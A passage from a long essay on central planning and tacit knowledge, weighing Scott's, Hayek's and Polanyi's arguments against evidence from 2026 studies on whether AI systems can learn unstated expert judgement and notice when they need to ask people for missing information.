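A manager who knows that the plant will make 120 units earns 40 by naming 120 and 30 by naming 110 or 130. Naming the true figure earns the most because each unit added to the target earns more than a unit produced above it, and each unit of shortfall loses more than either would earn. But if the ministry uses this year's answer to set next year's proposal, the ratchet returns and the manager again has a reason to hide capacity.

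Even a perfect version of this scheme would only get people to report what they can express as a number. Planners would learn how many parts the plant could make, but not what the press operator hears. Better information technology might help planners collect the scattered facts, but whether machine learning answers Hayek's objection depends partly on how much it can learn of what people can't report as numbers.

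### The case for plans and textbooks

Scott chose cases in which planning failed, as his subtitle makes clear. The economist Paul Seabright begins his 1999 review of the book, in the *London Review of Books*, with a case in which planning succeeded. In the early 1970s Aimé and Véronique Guibert, who had never made wine, bought a property in the Languedoc. Two professors told them that its microclimate was theoretically ideal and that a great wine didn't require an inherited tradition. The Guiberts planted and processed their grapes according to the latest science, and critics compared their first declared vintage, the 1978, to Château Lafite. Seabright remarks that nobody who hears the start of this story expects it to end well.

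The vineyard is also a single case, which Seabright picked because it succeeded. It supports textbook knowledge less than it seems to, because one of the professors, Émile Peynaud, had spent decades advising Bordeaux estates. The Guiberts may have benefited from his metis, or practical know-how, as well as his science. Still, the example shows that outsiders can sometimes replace local tradition with general knowledge and do very well.

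Seabright thinks Scott treats two claims as one. He accepts the first, that many planners mistook a tidy appearance for good results. In Ethiopia, for instance, officials made a farmer move a large, well-built house some twenty feet to line it up with its neighbours. Seabright rejects the broader suggestion that all plans based on simplification are bound to fail. He argues that almost everything fails in the sense of delivering less than its keenest supporters promise, but that modern medicine has not left the world worse off. Infant mortality has fallen dramatically as hygiene and public health displaced folk practices, which in some places included cutting umbilical cords with dirty sickles.

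He also complains that Scott never quite says whether Germany would have been better off without scientific forestry. That complaint seems fair, given the figures for spruce and beech. A 20 to 30% decline is serious, but it doesn't by itself show that planting spruce was a mistake for someone who wanted timber.

Scott's defenders can answer that he claims less than this. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) describes the book's conclusion as moderate advice to pay attention to local knowledge, distrust attempts to remake a whole society, and let the people affected help design policies. Scott also blames the worst disasters on a combination of conditions, including an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist it. In *High Modernism made our world* (2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell accepts much of the critique but finds Scott's alternative weak. He notes that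 most peasants, and nearly everyone else, do not want to return to a society organised around peasant knowledge.

This suggests another reply to Scott, that skilled people often try to make their own skill less necessary. When an online service fails, an engineer may restart the database on a hunch that comes from years of experience. Once the service is running again, she finds the cause and writes a program to detect and fix it automatically, so that she doesn't have to depend on a hunch next time. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo report in *Poor Economics* (2011) that many poor people who run tiny businesses or farms would rather their children had secure salaried jobs. A family that goes hungry when it misjudges the rains has good reason to want a more predictable life.

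A planner that values skilled people should therefore not assume that those people want their work to stay difficult. The press operator might be delighted with a sensor that catches worn bearings. But her wish for an easier job does not show that her skill has no value, and an automatic rule covers only the failures that somebody has already understood. The engineer's program restarts the database after a disk fault, but someone still has to deal with faults that nobody has seen before.

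### High-yield crops

The Green Revolution is the strongest example of standardised, science-led planning that worked. From the 1940s onwards, plant breeders developed short, sturdy varieties of wheat and rice that could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over. The varieties needed fertiliser and reliable water, and governments promoted all three together, especially in Asia and Latin America. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

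Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin, in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution, 1960 to 2000* (2003), estimated what would have happened if developing countries had gone without the new crop varieties. In 2000, crop yields there would have been 19.5 to 23.5% lower, food prices at least a third higher, and calorie intake roughly 13 to 14% lower. These estimates come from an economic model, so they are uncertain, but even an effect half as large would have kept a great many people from going hungry.

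Most of the harm was to things that yield figures leave out. Farmers in the Indian Punjab have pumped out groundwater much faster than rain replaces it. Heavy spraying killed insects that had kept pests under control. The gains were smallest in much of Africa, where farmers grew different crops in more varied conditions.

Farmers in Bali had long coordinated planting and irrigation through a network of water temples. In the 1970s, officials encouraged them to plant the new rice as often as possible without waiting for the temple calendar. Pests multiplied and water ran short. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing argues in *Priests and Programmers* (1991) that the temple schedules had balanced pest control against water supply. When neighbouring farms left their fields bare at the same time, pests had nowhere to go, but if all of them planted at the same time, there was not enough water. Most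 of the officials saw the temples as religious and did not look for an agricultural purpose.

Balinese farmers eventually returned to coordinated planting and could still grow new varieties of rice, so planners can combine scientific crops with local practice. The Green Revolution also had a safeguard that collectivisation lacked, because farmers in many places could try the new seeds on part of their land, compare the harvests, and refuse the seeds if they wished. Their decisions drew on some of what they knew about their own fields without anyone having to write it down.

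### Keeping what nobody can explain

Planners can sometimes preserve useful knowledge without knowing what it is. Intel adopted its "Copy Exactly" policy to do this. Making a computer chip takes hundreds of steps, and in the 1980s Intel often lost time and output when it moved a process from the plant that had developed it to another. Engineers at the new plant would choose different equipment or make what they considered small improvements, and some of these changes did damage no one had predicted.

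Intel responded by copying everything that might affect the process, down to fine details, as *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (McDonald, 1998) explains. An engineer needed a strong reason to depart from the original, such as physical impossibility or an overwhelming competitive advantage. Intel then compared the plants at several stages, from machine settings to electrical tests on the finished chips. If the results differed, engineers looked for something they had failed to copy.

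Intel's managers knew that some details mattered, but not which ones. In terms of the four conditions, they had awareness without detection, but still found a way to get access. They also had the motive, because faulty chips showed up quickly in tests and cost the company money. The policy preserves waste, as leaving the operator's routine alone does. It also discourages improvement and needs a working original. A planner could set up a second press shop the same way, by copying the first one along with its warm-up routine, but it couldn't copy the operator.

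The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a much older example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, wash them to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, and boil the liquid. They leave the solids for two more days before baking them. The work takes up a large part of their day. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and, with the less poisonous varieties, prevents immediate illness. But enough cyanide can remain to cause goitre or nerve damage after years of eating manioc prepared this way.

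A reformer who wanted to save labour might drop every step in processing manioc that made no visible difference. Meals would taste fine and nobody would fall ill that month. The women who prepare the manioc could not defend the extra steps by explaining the chemistry, because they learned the procedure without it. According to Henrich, something like this happened in Africa after the Portuguese brought manioc there from South America in the early 1600s. The crop spread without the Amazonian methods of processing it, and cyanide poisoning remains a health problem in some regions.

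Unlike the press operator, the women can describe every step and teach it to a newcomer, but they can't say what each step is for. A planner can write down the manioc procedure in an afternoon, but is more likely to go wrong by deciding that a step with no stated reason is a waste of time.

A planner shouldn't keep every tradition either, as the dirty sickles show. Suppose a step takes 1 unit of labour a year, and dropping it, if it's necessary, would cause harm worth 100 units after ten years. Ignoring interest, the planner should keep the step if there is more than a 10% chance that it's necessary. A planner that looks only at the first year's results will drop it however likely it is to be necessary. A better planner could also test the flour for cyanide and learn within a day what would take years to learn from experience, but it would have to suspect a slow poison first.

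### Would AI planners face the same limits?

German foresters relied on a standard tree and a set of tables partly because no official could keep track of every tree in a forest. An AI planner could use a separate record for each tree and press, and check 12 million products more easily than an office in Moscow could. This should reduce the errors that come from limited attention. But Scott points out that simplification also depends on the planner's purpose. The foresters wanted timber and revenue, so they had no interest in a full description of the forest. A planner with the same goal and unlimited attention would still have no reason to care about the peasants' medicines.

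Soviet managers lied to protect their bonuses and careers. An AI planner may have no career to protect, and it could gather many facts from sensors, but it would still depend on people for some information. Those people would have reasons to mislead it if it used their answers to raise their targets or replace them. The planner might also be in the manager's position. If its owners can't follow its work in detail, they will need a summary figure to judge it by, and Nove's point about totals would apply to that figure.

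Slow feedback is harder to avoid. A faster planner can't make a spruce grow faster, so it would see the results of the second rotation no sooner than the foresters did. It could do better by comparing old plantations in different countries, testing soils for early signs of decline, or leaving some mixed forest for comparison. Each of these costs money now, but the information may only be useful decades later. A planner that charges interest as the soil-rent foresters did, or that receives its reward after a year, would have little reason to do any of them.

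AI planners could also enforce their plans more thoroughly than any human government has. German peasants kept grazing animals and collecting firewood in the planned forests because the foresters couldn't police them. Soviet factories kept running partly because unofficial agents, called "pushers", bartered for parts the plan had failed to deliver. This evasion frustrated the planners, but it also repaired some of their mistakes. An AI planner with a camera on every press could immediately stop the operator's unauthorised warm-ups.

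## Can machines learn what experts cannot put into words?

An AI planner with a camera on every press would have a lot of data about the factory. Whether it could manage without the operator depends partly on how much of her skill it could learn from that data. For a long time, computers could pick up very little of this kind of skill, because programmers had to write down the rules that a computer followed. Computers played good chess long before they could recognise faces, because nobody can state the rules for recognising a face.

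In a 2021 essay in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati observes that machine learning has reversed this difficulty. Once the internet supplied plenty of labelled pictures and recordings, systems learned from examples to do things that people can do but can't explain. He thinks researchers now too often make systems learn from data what people could simply tell them. One team trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube instead of giving it the puzzle's simple rules. Kambhampati compares this to a new employee who refuses to be told the company's procedures and insists on learning them by watching.

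A system that learns only from examples may also learn the wrong thing. Kambhampati mentions a commercially approved melanoma detector that was easily misled by surgical ink next to harmless moles. A detector trained on recordings from the press shop might learn the sound of the operator walking over to a press. It would predict her stoppages very well, but it would lose that cue when she retired.

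### What the recordings leave out

Some writers think AI systems will never acquire certain knowledge, however much data they have. *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, describes a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from earlier meetings, but she experiences these cues as a single impression and couldn't list them.

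The essay considers the objection that a model trained on video and audio might detect the same patterns as the manager without sharing her experience. Polanyi wrote that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves. According to the essay, driving is mostly seeing and moving, in a physically constrained setting with few possible actions. The manager has to interpret another person's intentions, using an understanding built up over years in the same community. The way she asks her questions affects what the client reveals, and her reputation suffers if she is wrong.

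These differences are real, but they mostly concern how she acquired her skill and why she pays attention. They don't show that a model would be worse at predicting which borrowers will repay. The essay concedes that large systems may absorb tacit knowledge without anyone telling them what to look for, and it includes no measurements of how much they absorb.

Its argument about data is stronger. Somebody has to decide what to record, and a bank might keep the transcript, the accounts and the outcome of the loan but not the handshake or the pauses. A model can't learn from cues that nobody recorded, and the people who chose what to record used the same judgement that the model is supposed to learn.

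### Comparing stated criteria with learned judgement

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's judgement a model can learn from examples but not from a list of criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them, from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The judgements were decisions that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted or which stories readers voted for, and the researchers turned them into 42 prediction tasks.

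For each task they built up to three models:

- The program model uses only measures that a computer program can calculate, such as whether code passes its tests or how long a text is.
- The criteria model adds criteria stated in words, such as whether a story's tension keeps the pages turning, and a language model scores each text on them.
- The trained model is a language model that learns directly from the texts and from what people chose.

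These correspond roughly to training an AI system with verifiable rewards, rubrics and reward models. The articulability gap is the part of people's shared judgement that the trained model predicts but the criteria model doesn't.

A model's score is the chance that it ranks a text people favoured above one they didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on short stories, the trained model scored 0.792, which is 0.292 better than guessing. The criteria model scored 0.665, or 0.165 better than guessing. The stated criteria therefore captured 57% of what the trained model could predict, leaving a gap of 43%. The same calculation for some other tasks gives:

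| What the models predicted | Program model | Criteria model | Trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| How often others cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Votes on answers to maths questions | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Votes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Which answer a programmer accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 12% |

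Creative writing and academic peer review had the largest gaps, at 34 to 39% of shared preference for the fields as a whole. Stated criteria such as misdirection captured most of what the trained model had learned about jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

Mathematics and coding also had gaps, although developers usually treat them as fields where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, checking whether an answer was correct scored at most 0.55 at predicting which answer the questioner accepted. Criteria such as a brief, clear argument did better. In coding, Spangher and colleagues report gaps of up to 28%, but the 28% comes from a task about which proposed code changes a project adopts, and they describe the model trained for that task as provisional. Without that task, the largest gap is 12%.

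The program model is also weaker than its name suggests. Only 17 of its 940 measures verified a fact about the text, and all 17 ran tests on code. Nearly all the rest measured surface features such as length. The researchers later built proper checks for other fields, but most applied to few of the texts and added almost nothing to the predictions.

### Could better criteria close the gap?

A gap might appear only because the researchers had missed some criteria. They used four automated methods to search for criteria, then estimated how much the missing ones could add. Ecologists estimate the number of unseen species in a similar way, from how often a new sample includes a species they haven't seen before. For the short stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimated a maximum of 0.668. They also tried better wording, which added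 at most 0.05 on any task, and stronger language models as judges, which added less. Combining the criteria in more flexible ways made no difference.

Another possibility is that the trained model had learned irrelevant cues, like the ink beside the moles. In data from a cartoon-caption contest, a simple model could tell the finalists from other entries almost perfectly (a score of 0.996) because the magazine's files used curly quotation marks and the pool of entries didn't. Its score fell to 0.73 when the researchers first standardised the punctuation. They searched for similar cues in every task. In the short stories, removing them lowered the trained model's score from 0.79 towards 0.73, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

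Mixing communities together can also make judgement look harder to put into words than it is. For four online forums devoted to fiction, the criteria model scored 0.606 at predicting which posts moderators removed, against 0.889 for the trained model. When the researchers fitted the criteria to one forum alone, the criteria model scored 0.837. Much of the judgement that had seemed impossible to state probably reflected differences between the forums' posted rules. In a test on eight tasks, fitting subgroups separately did not close the gap between the two models. But a planner that wrote one rubric for ten different factories could easily mistake differences between the factories for expertise that cannot be written down.

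The evidence on peer review is weaker than the size of its gaps suggests. In the notes to their detailed results, the researchers say that the gap for paper acceptances is not settled and that further searching could narrow the gap for citations. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might have stated criteria that the automated search missed.

Spangher and colleagues avoid calling the gap tacit knowledge. They ruled out other explanations one by one, but they haven't shown that the gap matches anything a person knows and can't say. Two people who compared texts with large and small gaps often pointed to clear writing, a twist or a novel idea. They could name these qualities but found them hard to describe further, which resembles what Polanyi said about reading moods in a face.

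### When stated criteria do the choosing

A gap in prediction matters to a planner only if it changes the planner's choices. The researchers looked at cases where people had picked from a group, such as several answers to the same question, and compared how often each model's top choice was among people's picks. They call the difference selection regret. The trained model's top choice was among people's picks 17 percentage points more often than the criteria model's for paper citations, and 6 points more often for short stories. The trained model did better in 13 of 16 tasks. When the researchers widened the prediction gap by leaving out criteria, regret generally rose too.

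A small gap doesn't guarantee small regret. The gap was smaller for accepted answers to maths questions than for votes on those answers, but the regret was larger, at about 7 points compared with 1 point. When the candidates are close in quality, a slightly worse judge will pick the wrong one more often.

The study also makes a claim close to Goodhart's law, that emphasising stated criteria loses the preferences nobody has stated, while emphasising those unstated preferences does not lose the stated criteria. The experiment is fairly modest. For each writing prompt or question, the researchers used language models to produce 18 responses in different styles, added human responses, and ranked the pool with both models. On average, the trained model's top-ranked response came at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked response came at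 about the 60th percentile of the trained model's ranking. A response picked at random would average the 50th.

In one pool of stories about a necromancer, the criteria model selected a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with plenty of escalation and a clear payoff. The trained model selected a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Across thousands of generated stories, the trained model gave more weight than the criteria model to rhythm, subtext and voice.

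Part of this asymmetry comes from the design, because the trained model can use the stated criteria too, while the criteria model can use nothing else. No people judged the generated texts, so both models might have been wrong about them. The researchers left training a writing system on either model's scores to future work, so the result gives developers a reason to worry about rubrics but doesn't show that training on one makes writing worse.

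### Writing a guide from what experts did

A trained model can copy a judgement without explaining it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to get an explanation as well. They showed 320 real conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each included a young pupil's mistake in maths, a novice tutor's reply and the reply that an experienced teacher would have given. They asked the model to write out the steps of the experts' thinking, and compared the result with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

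They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, randomly assigned them to groups with different guides or no guide, and asked each to reply to five mistakes. After exclusions, 456 people remained. Language models scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for care towards the pupil. On average, novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the framework from the interviews scored 0.43 points below the experts, and those with the guide drawn from the conversations scored about the same as the experts.

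Novices learned more from the experts' behaviour than from the experts' own account, which seems to give Polanyi some support. However, about four fifths of the advantage over the interview framework came from care, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The guide's instructions were to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the novices who used it opened with something like "Good try". The interview framework included encouragement only as one option in a long list. Some of the difference may also come from the format, since the guide was a set of instructions and the framework was a classification of errors, strategies and intentions.

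GPT-4o also wrote replies using general advice that two colleges had published on correcting students. These replies scored about as well overall as those based on the extracted guide, though lower on usefulness. Eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of replies and broadly agreed with the automatic scores, more closely on care than on usefulness. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the guides it extracted.

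Even with these limits, the method could help a planner, because it replaces interviews with records that many organisations already keep. But it works on knowledge that somebody can put into words, such as "acknowledge the effort first", which is an ordinary instruction once the guide exists. The operator could tell the planner only that "it sounded off", and her work produces no transcripts from which a language model could write a better account.

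### Does AI answer Hayek?

If machines can learn from recordings what people can't put into words, AI might weaken Hayek's argument that central planners cannot use knowledge scattered among millions of people. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that cameras, sensors and language models can codify tacit knowledge, which would erode the advantages of leaving decisions to people on the spot.

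Much of that knowledge has never been recorded. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, give the example of neighbours who keep saying they would like a coffee shop on their street. They accept that language models are good at getting the gist of implicit knowledge, but think the models tend towards a bland average of what is online. To collect the rest, a planner would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person". People have resisted such surveillance by earlier planners, and Drago and Laine expect them to resist it again.

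The obstacle is much smaller in a factory, which can put a microphone on every press without monitoring anyone's private life, so AI may do far more for planning inside a firm than for planning a whole economy. Neighbours who want a coffee shop could also say so, which means their knowledge is undocumented rather than strictly tacit.

Hayek also observed that some knowledge doesn't exist until people compete. The Cosmos Institute essay illustrates this with the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 over the rest of the company's objections. Surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. According to the essay, people came to want one partly because it existed, so no amount of earlier data about what they wanted would have revealed the demand.

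Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and a good planner might have noticed the same thing. But only sales could show that he was right. An AI planner could also run that kind of trial by launching products, but it would have to back some ideas that its own forecasts rated poorly, or let other people back them. Competition does this without anyone arranging it, because people with different opinions risk their own money.

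More data won't help a planner that fails to act on the facts it already has. The essay retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner about a mother who pays five dollars for a toy to calm her teething child. The toy turns out to be marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She knew she had the marbles and a container, but had never thought to make the toy.

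AI therefore partly answers Hayek's argument. It makes scattered facts much easier to collect and can learn some skills that people have but can't describe, but it doesn't provide facts that nobody has recorded or the results of trials that nobody has run.

### Which kinds of knowledge still need people?

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge differ in how easily a planner can acquire them without the person who has them. Relational knowledge, which is tacit only because nobody has passed it on, is the easiest. The maths tutors probably left out some of what they did for this sort of reason, and GPT-4o could write it down from their replies. The operator's knowledge that the night shift overloads the fourth press is similar, since a load sensor would reveal it or the planner could ask her. Kambhampati's point about readily available knowledge applies here, because it would be wasteful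 to learn such things from a year of recordings when somebody could explain them in a sentence.

Somatic knowledge, which depends on the body, is harder to write down. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disagrees with Collins, arguing that no set of rules could capture a skill like cycling even in principle, because its variables continuously affect one another. Even if that is right, a system may learn such a skill from examples, as self-driving cars show.

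However, it needs examples of the right kind. The factory may have thirty years of records of when the operator stopped a press, but no recordings of what she heard. If she stops a press twice a week, microphones installed today would capture about 100 examples a year. That may be too few, although recordings of presses running normally would help. In two of the tasks that Spangher and colleagues studied, a model trained on an eighth of the data showed no detectable advantage over stated criteria and known irrelevant cues. In one of those tasks, an eighth of the data was at most about 3,000 texts. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, suggests collecting experts' early impressions over long periods, because logs and documents often omit them. The operator could press a button whenever something sounded slightly wrong, even if she let the press run. This would give the detector many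 more examples, including the doubtful cases that her stoppages leave out.

A machine that has read about a physical skill may still be unable to pass it on. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on a set of practical tasks without human guidance. One group relied on the internet, and the other had the leading language models of mid-2025. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole set. A trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit, and newer models may do better. The trial also had no group working beside an experienced person, so it can't show that the novices lacked tacit knowledge in particular. But the result fits Collins's finding that none of the laser builders succeeded from written sources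 alone.

Collective knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a society, has been easier for machines to learn than Collins's account might suggest, at least where it leaves written traces. In the short-story work, a trained model learned part of what a community of readers likes, including some of what automated searches couldn't express in words. Gaps also tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgement, as one would expect if the missing part were collective. This pattern is weak evidence, because the researchers screened about forty possible explanations and say that no single correlation would survive a correction for the number tried.

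Collins remains sceptical. He and his co-author Thorne argue that scientists decide which papers to take seriously partly through knowledge that forms in conversation within small, closed groups. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), they think language models cannot currently access this knowledge, and that much of the models' apparent progress comes from people writing down more of what they say. The peer-review results are compatible with this view. A trained model that read the submissions scored 0.777 at predicting which ones a conference accepted, while the average recommendation of half a paper's reviewers scored 0.881. The reviewers had an advantage because their recommendations feed into the decision, but they may also know things about their field that no submission contains.

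Sometimes the written record captures almost none of the experts' judgement. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which sketches the television show *Saturday Night Live* would cut after dress rehearsal, and neither the program model nor the criteria model did better than chance. They suggest that the decisions depended on the performance and the mood in the room. With only 72 scripts, they could have missed a moderate effect, but scripts don't record whether the audience laughed.

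Collective standards also change, so a planner can't learn them once and then do without the people who hold them. The operator's past stoppages may show how much risk she and her colleagues have thought worth taking to keep a press running. If the plant starts making brake parts, they might decide to accept less risk, and earlier recordings wouldn't include that decision.

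## Do AI agents notice when they need someone's undocumented knowledge?

If the plant starts making brake parts, the planner could ask the operator and her colleagues how much risk they would accept, but it first has to notice that it can no longer answer this from its records. This is detection, the second of the four conditions. Several experiments from 2026 test it in AI agents built on language models. In most of them, researchers hide some information from the agent, give it someone to ask, and record whether it asks.

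### Planning with facts missing

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks in routing, staffing, scheduling and similar work. The agent gets a short request, the organisation's records and a solver, which is a program that finds the best plan once the agent has written the problem out mathematically. An informant, called the operator, knows things about the day that the records omit or get wrong, such as a truck breakdown that morning or a nurse's lapsed certificate.

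The researchers used solvers to work out what each hidden fact is worth. They took the safest plan an agent could choose without knowing whether the fact holds, and calculated how far it could fall short of the best plan. If the shortfall is zero, asking about the fact can't improve the decision. They also gave many of the useful facts a "twin", which is a similar-sounding fact about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. An agent that asks about everything will learn both, while one that thinks about its plan should mostly learn the useful facts.

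In one task, the agent plans a morning of door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 11:40, but the informant knows that today it must be back by 10:00. An agent that trusts the records may give vehicle 1 a route that ends at 11:00, which makes the plan unworkable. An agent that allows for either deadline could end up with a plan that covers 35% more distance than necessary. The informant also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. This deadline doesn't change which plan is best, although it sounds as important as vehicle 1's.

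The informant answers only questions about specific objects. The agent learns about the 10:00 deadline if it asks "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", but it learns nothing if it asks "Any other constraints?"

The same task shows why it is hard to judge questions one at a time. It has an unrecorded rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. If an agent knows only the records, this limit makes no difference to its best plan. Once the agent has learned all the other facts, not knowing the limit could mean a 14% loss, while the 10:00 deadline has become worth less than 1%. The earlier calculation of what a veteran's advice is worth avoided this difficulty because it had only one unknown.

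To find out how people answer such questions, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the informant in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks. They were not experts and read the facts from notes on a screen. The planning agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced an unworkable first plan in 33% of these sessions, compared with 48.5% of runs with an ordinary language model as the informant. When the agent had every fact from the start, the shares were 6% and 3%.

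People were less helpful than the language model after a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies to one, they rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for the language model. The agent still recovered in most cases, and after revisions 8% of plans were unworkable with people and 6% with the language model. But a test with an unusually forthcoming simulated colleague may overstate how well agents recover at work. The researchers therefore built a second simulated informant that imitates the participants' habits, and used it to compare four models on all 43 tasks:

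| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. GLM-5.3 Flash asked too few questions. The other three models asked plenty, but were only 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to learn a useful fact than to learn a twin. On 17 of the larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task on those, and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

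The agent could have done better by changing vehicle 1's return time in its model and using its solver to see whether the best plan changed. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking possible questions in roughly this way.

These results come from a single run of each task, and the researchers describe the work as ongoing. The ban on general questions also makes the test harder than it would be in most workplaces, where "Is there anything I should know about today?" is often a good question. That question would be less useful with the press operator, who couldn't list what she listens for.

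### A program that ran and failed every test

Agents in Ask2Decide had reason to suspect that something was missing. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that apparently did not suspect this. Its task was to write a function that sets up an engine for answering questions from a collection of documents. The researchers supplied all the existing code that the function depended on, along with notes on that code from the agent's earlier exploration.

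The agent's program ran without errors but failed every test because it broke two unwritten conventions. The project put each search query into a standard template before converting it to numbers, so the stored passages needed the same template. The agent left it out. It also didn't register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the project got theirs, so those parts used a default model without any warning. The agent never looked for either convention, and its written reasoning gave no sign that it thought anything was missing.

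The researchers chose this single case as an illustration. Across a benchmark of specialised programming tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1%. Giving it the code that each solution depended on raised this to only roughly 23%.

Their remedy, PRAXIS, makes the agent practise on functions that already work in the project. It deletes their contents and has the agent rewrite them from a description. It then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ, for up to three rounds of revision. The agent writes short notes about what it got wrong, and PRAXIS attaches them to the relevant code and to code connected with it. The notes appear automatically whenever the agent later opens that code, because an agent that doesn't know it is missing something won't search for it. The researchers kept the practice functions separate from the ones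 in the test.

With PRAXIS, the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the best rival method. When it had to search for the notes instead of seeing them automatically, it solved 28.2%. The percentages imply a total of 131 tasks, so the agent solved only about five more when it saw the notes automatically.

The notes helped some models much more than others. Qwen3.6-Plus went from 26.0% to 27.5%, a gain of two tasks. GPT-5.5 started below the other models but gained the most, going from 16.0% to 42.8%, so a model can be good at using a project's conventions and still fail to discover them on its own.

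PRAXIS reveals gaps without consulting a developer, by giving the agent problems with known answers. A factory planner could do something similar by predicting which presses the operator will stop and comparing its predictions with what she does. Repeated misses would mean that she was either responding to something the planner had overlooked or stopping presses for no good reason. The mechanic's findings could help the planner tell which.

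### Asking after repeated failure

Agents can also use failure as a signal to ask for help. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tried this in Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and make tools. An agent that needs stone may wander the surface without finding any, while an experienced player knows to dig down. In their system, the agent first tries to correct its own mistakes. If it fails more than three times in a row, a separate language model questions a human expert and turns the answers into a new plan.

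Ten people who had played Minecraft before each helped the agent with 15 tasks. The agent didn't need help on the easy ones. The results on the others were:

| | Success on medium tasks | Expert's time per task | Success on hard tasks | Expert's time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert | 64% | none | 10% | none |
| Expert reads the agent's log and gives advice | 86% | 81 seconds | 68% | 310 seconds |
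| Trained model questions the expert | 96% | 33 seconds | 82% | 79 seconds |

The researchers trained the questioning model by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions, with no Minecraft material, so it learned a fairly general way of asking for information and using the answers. But it did not learn when to ask, because the researchers set the limit of three failures themselves. On one hard task, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. Raising it further sharply reduced the success rate.

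Counting failures works in Minecraft because a stuck agent runs out of time on its current step. It would not have helped the coding agent, whose program appeared to work. In the factory, a similar rule would have the planner consult the operator after a series of breakdowns, but not when parts that passed inspection were going to crack two years later.

Agents can also stop searching too soon when the evidence they need is available. *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 667 requests about places, routes and outings in part of a city. The agents could search map data and about 200,000 social-media posts and comments. A typical hard request might be to visit a popular sunset spot and a café with short-legged dogs while both are open, driving as little as possible.

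On average, agents answered 89.4% of the simplest requests correctly and 40.2% of the hardest. A score for gathering the necessary evidence fell from 96.5% to 64.6%. Dong and colleagues report that agents often decided before they had everything they needed, or used up their 30 tool calls first. The formula they give for the evidence score measures how much of what an agent retrieved was relevant, so pointless searches may also have lowered it.

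Searching for longer was not enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tended to stop early and succeeded on 14% of the hardest trip-planning requests. Qwen3.5-27B processed more than three times as much text per request as Gemini but succeeded on only 11%. Some agents had the evidence and still planned badly because they minimised driving distance and paid too little attention to closing times.

### Actions that improve the evidence

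*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) argues that agents should check whether their evidence is good enough before they act on it. It borrows the term "epistemic action" from cognitive science, where it means an action that improves the basis for a decision without directly advancing the task. For example, someone solving a Rubik's Cube may turn the whole cube over to see the far side, which leaves the puzzle unchanged but can show which move to make next.

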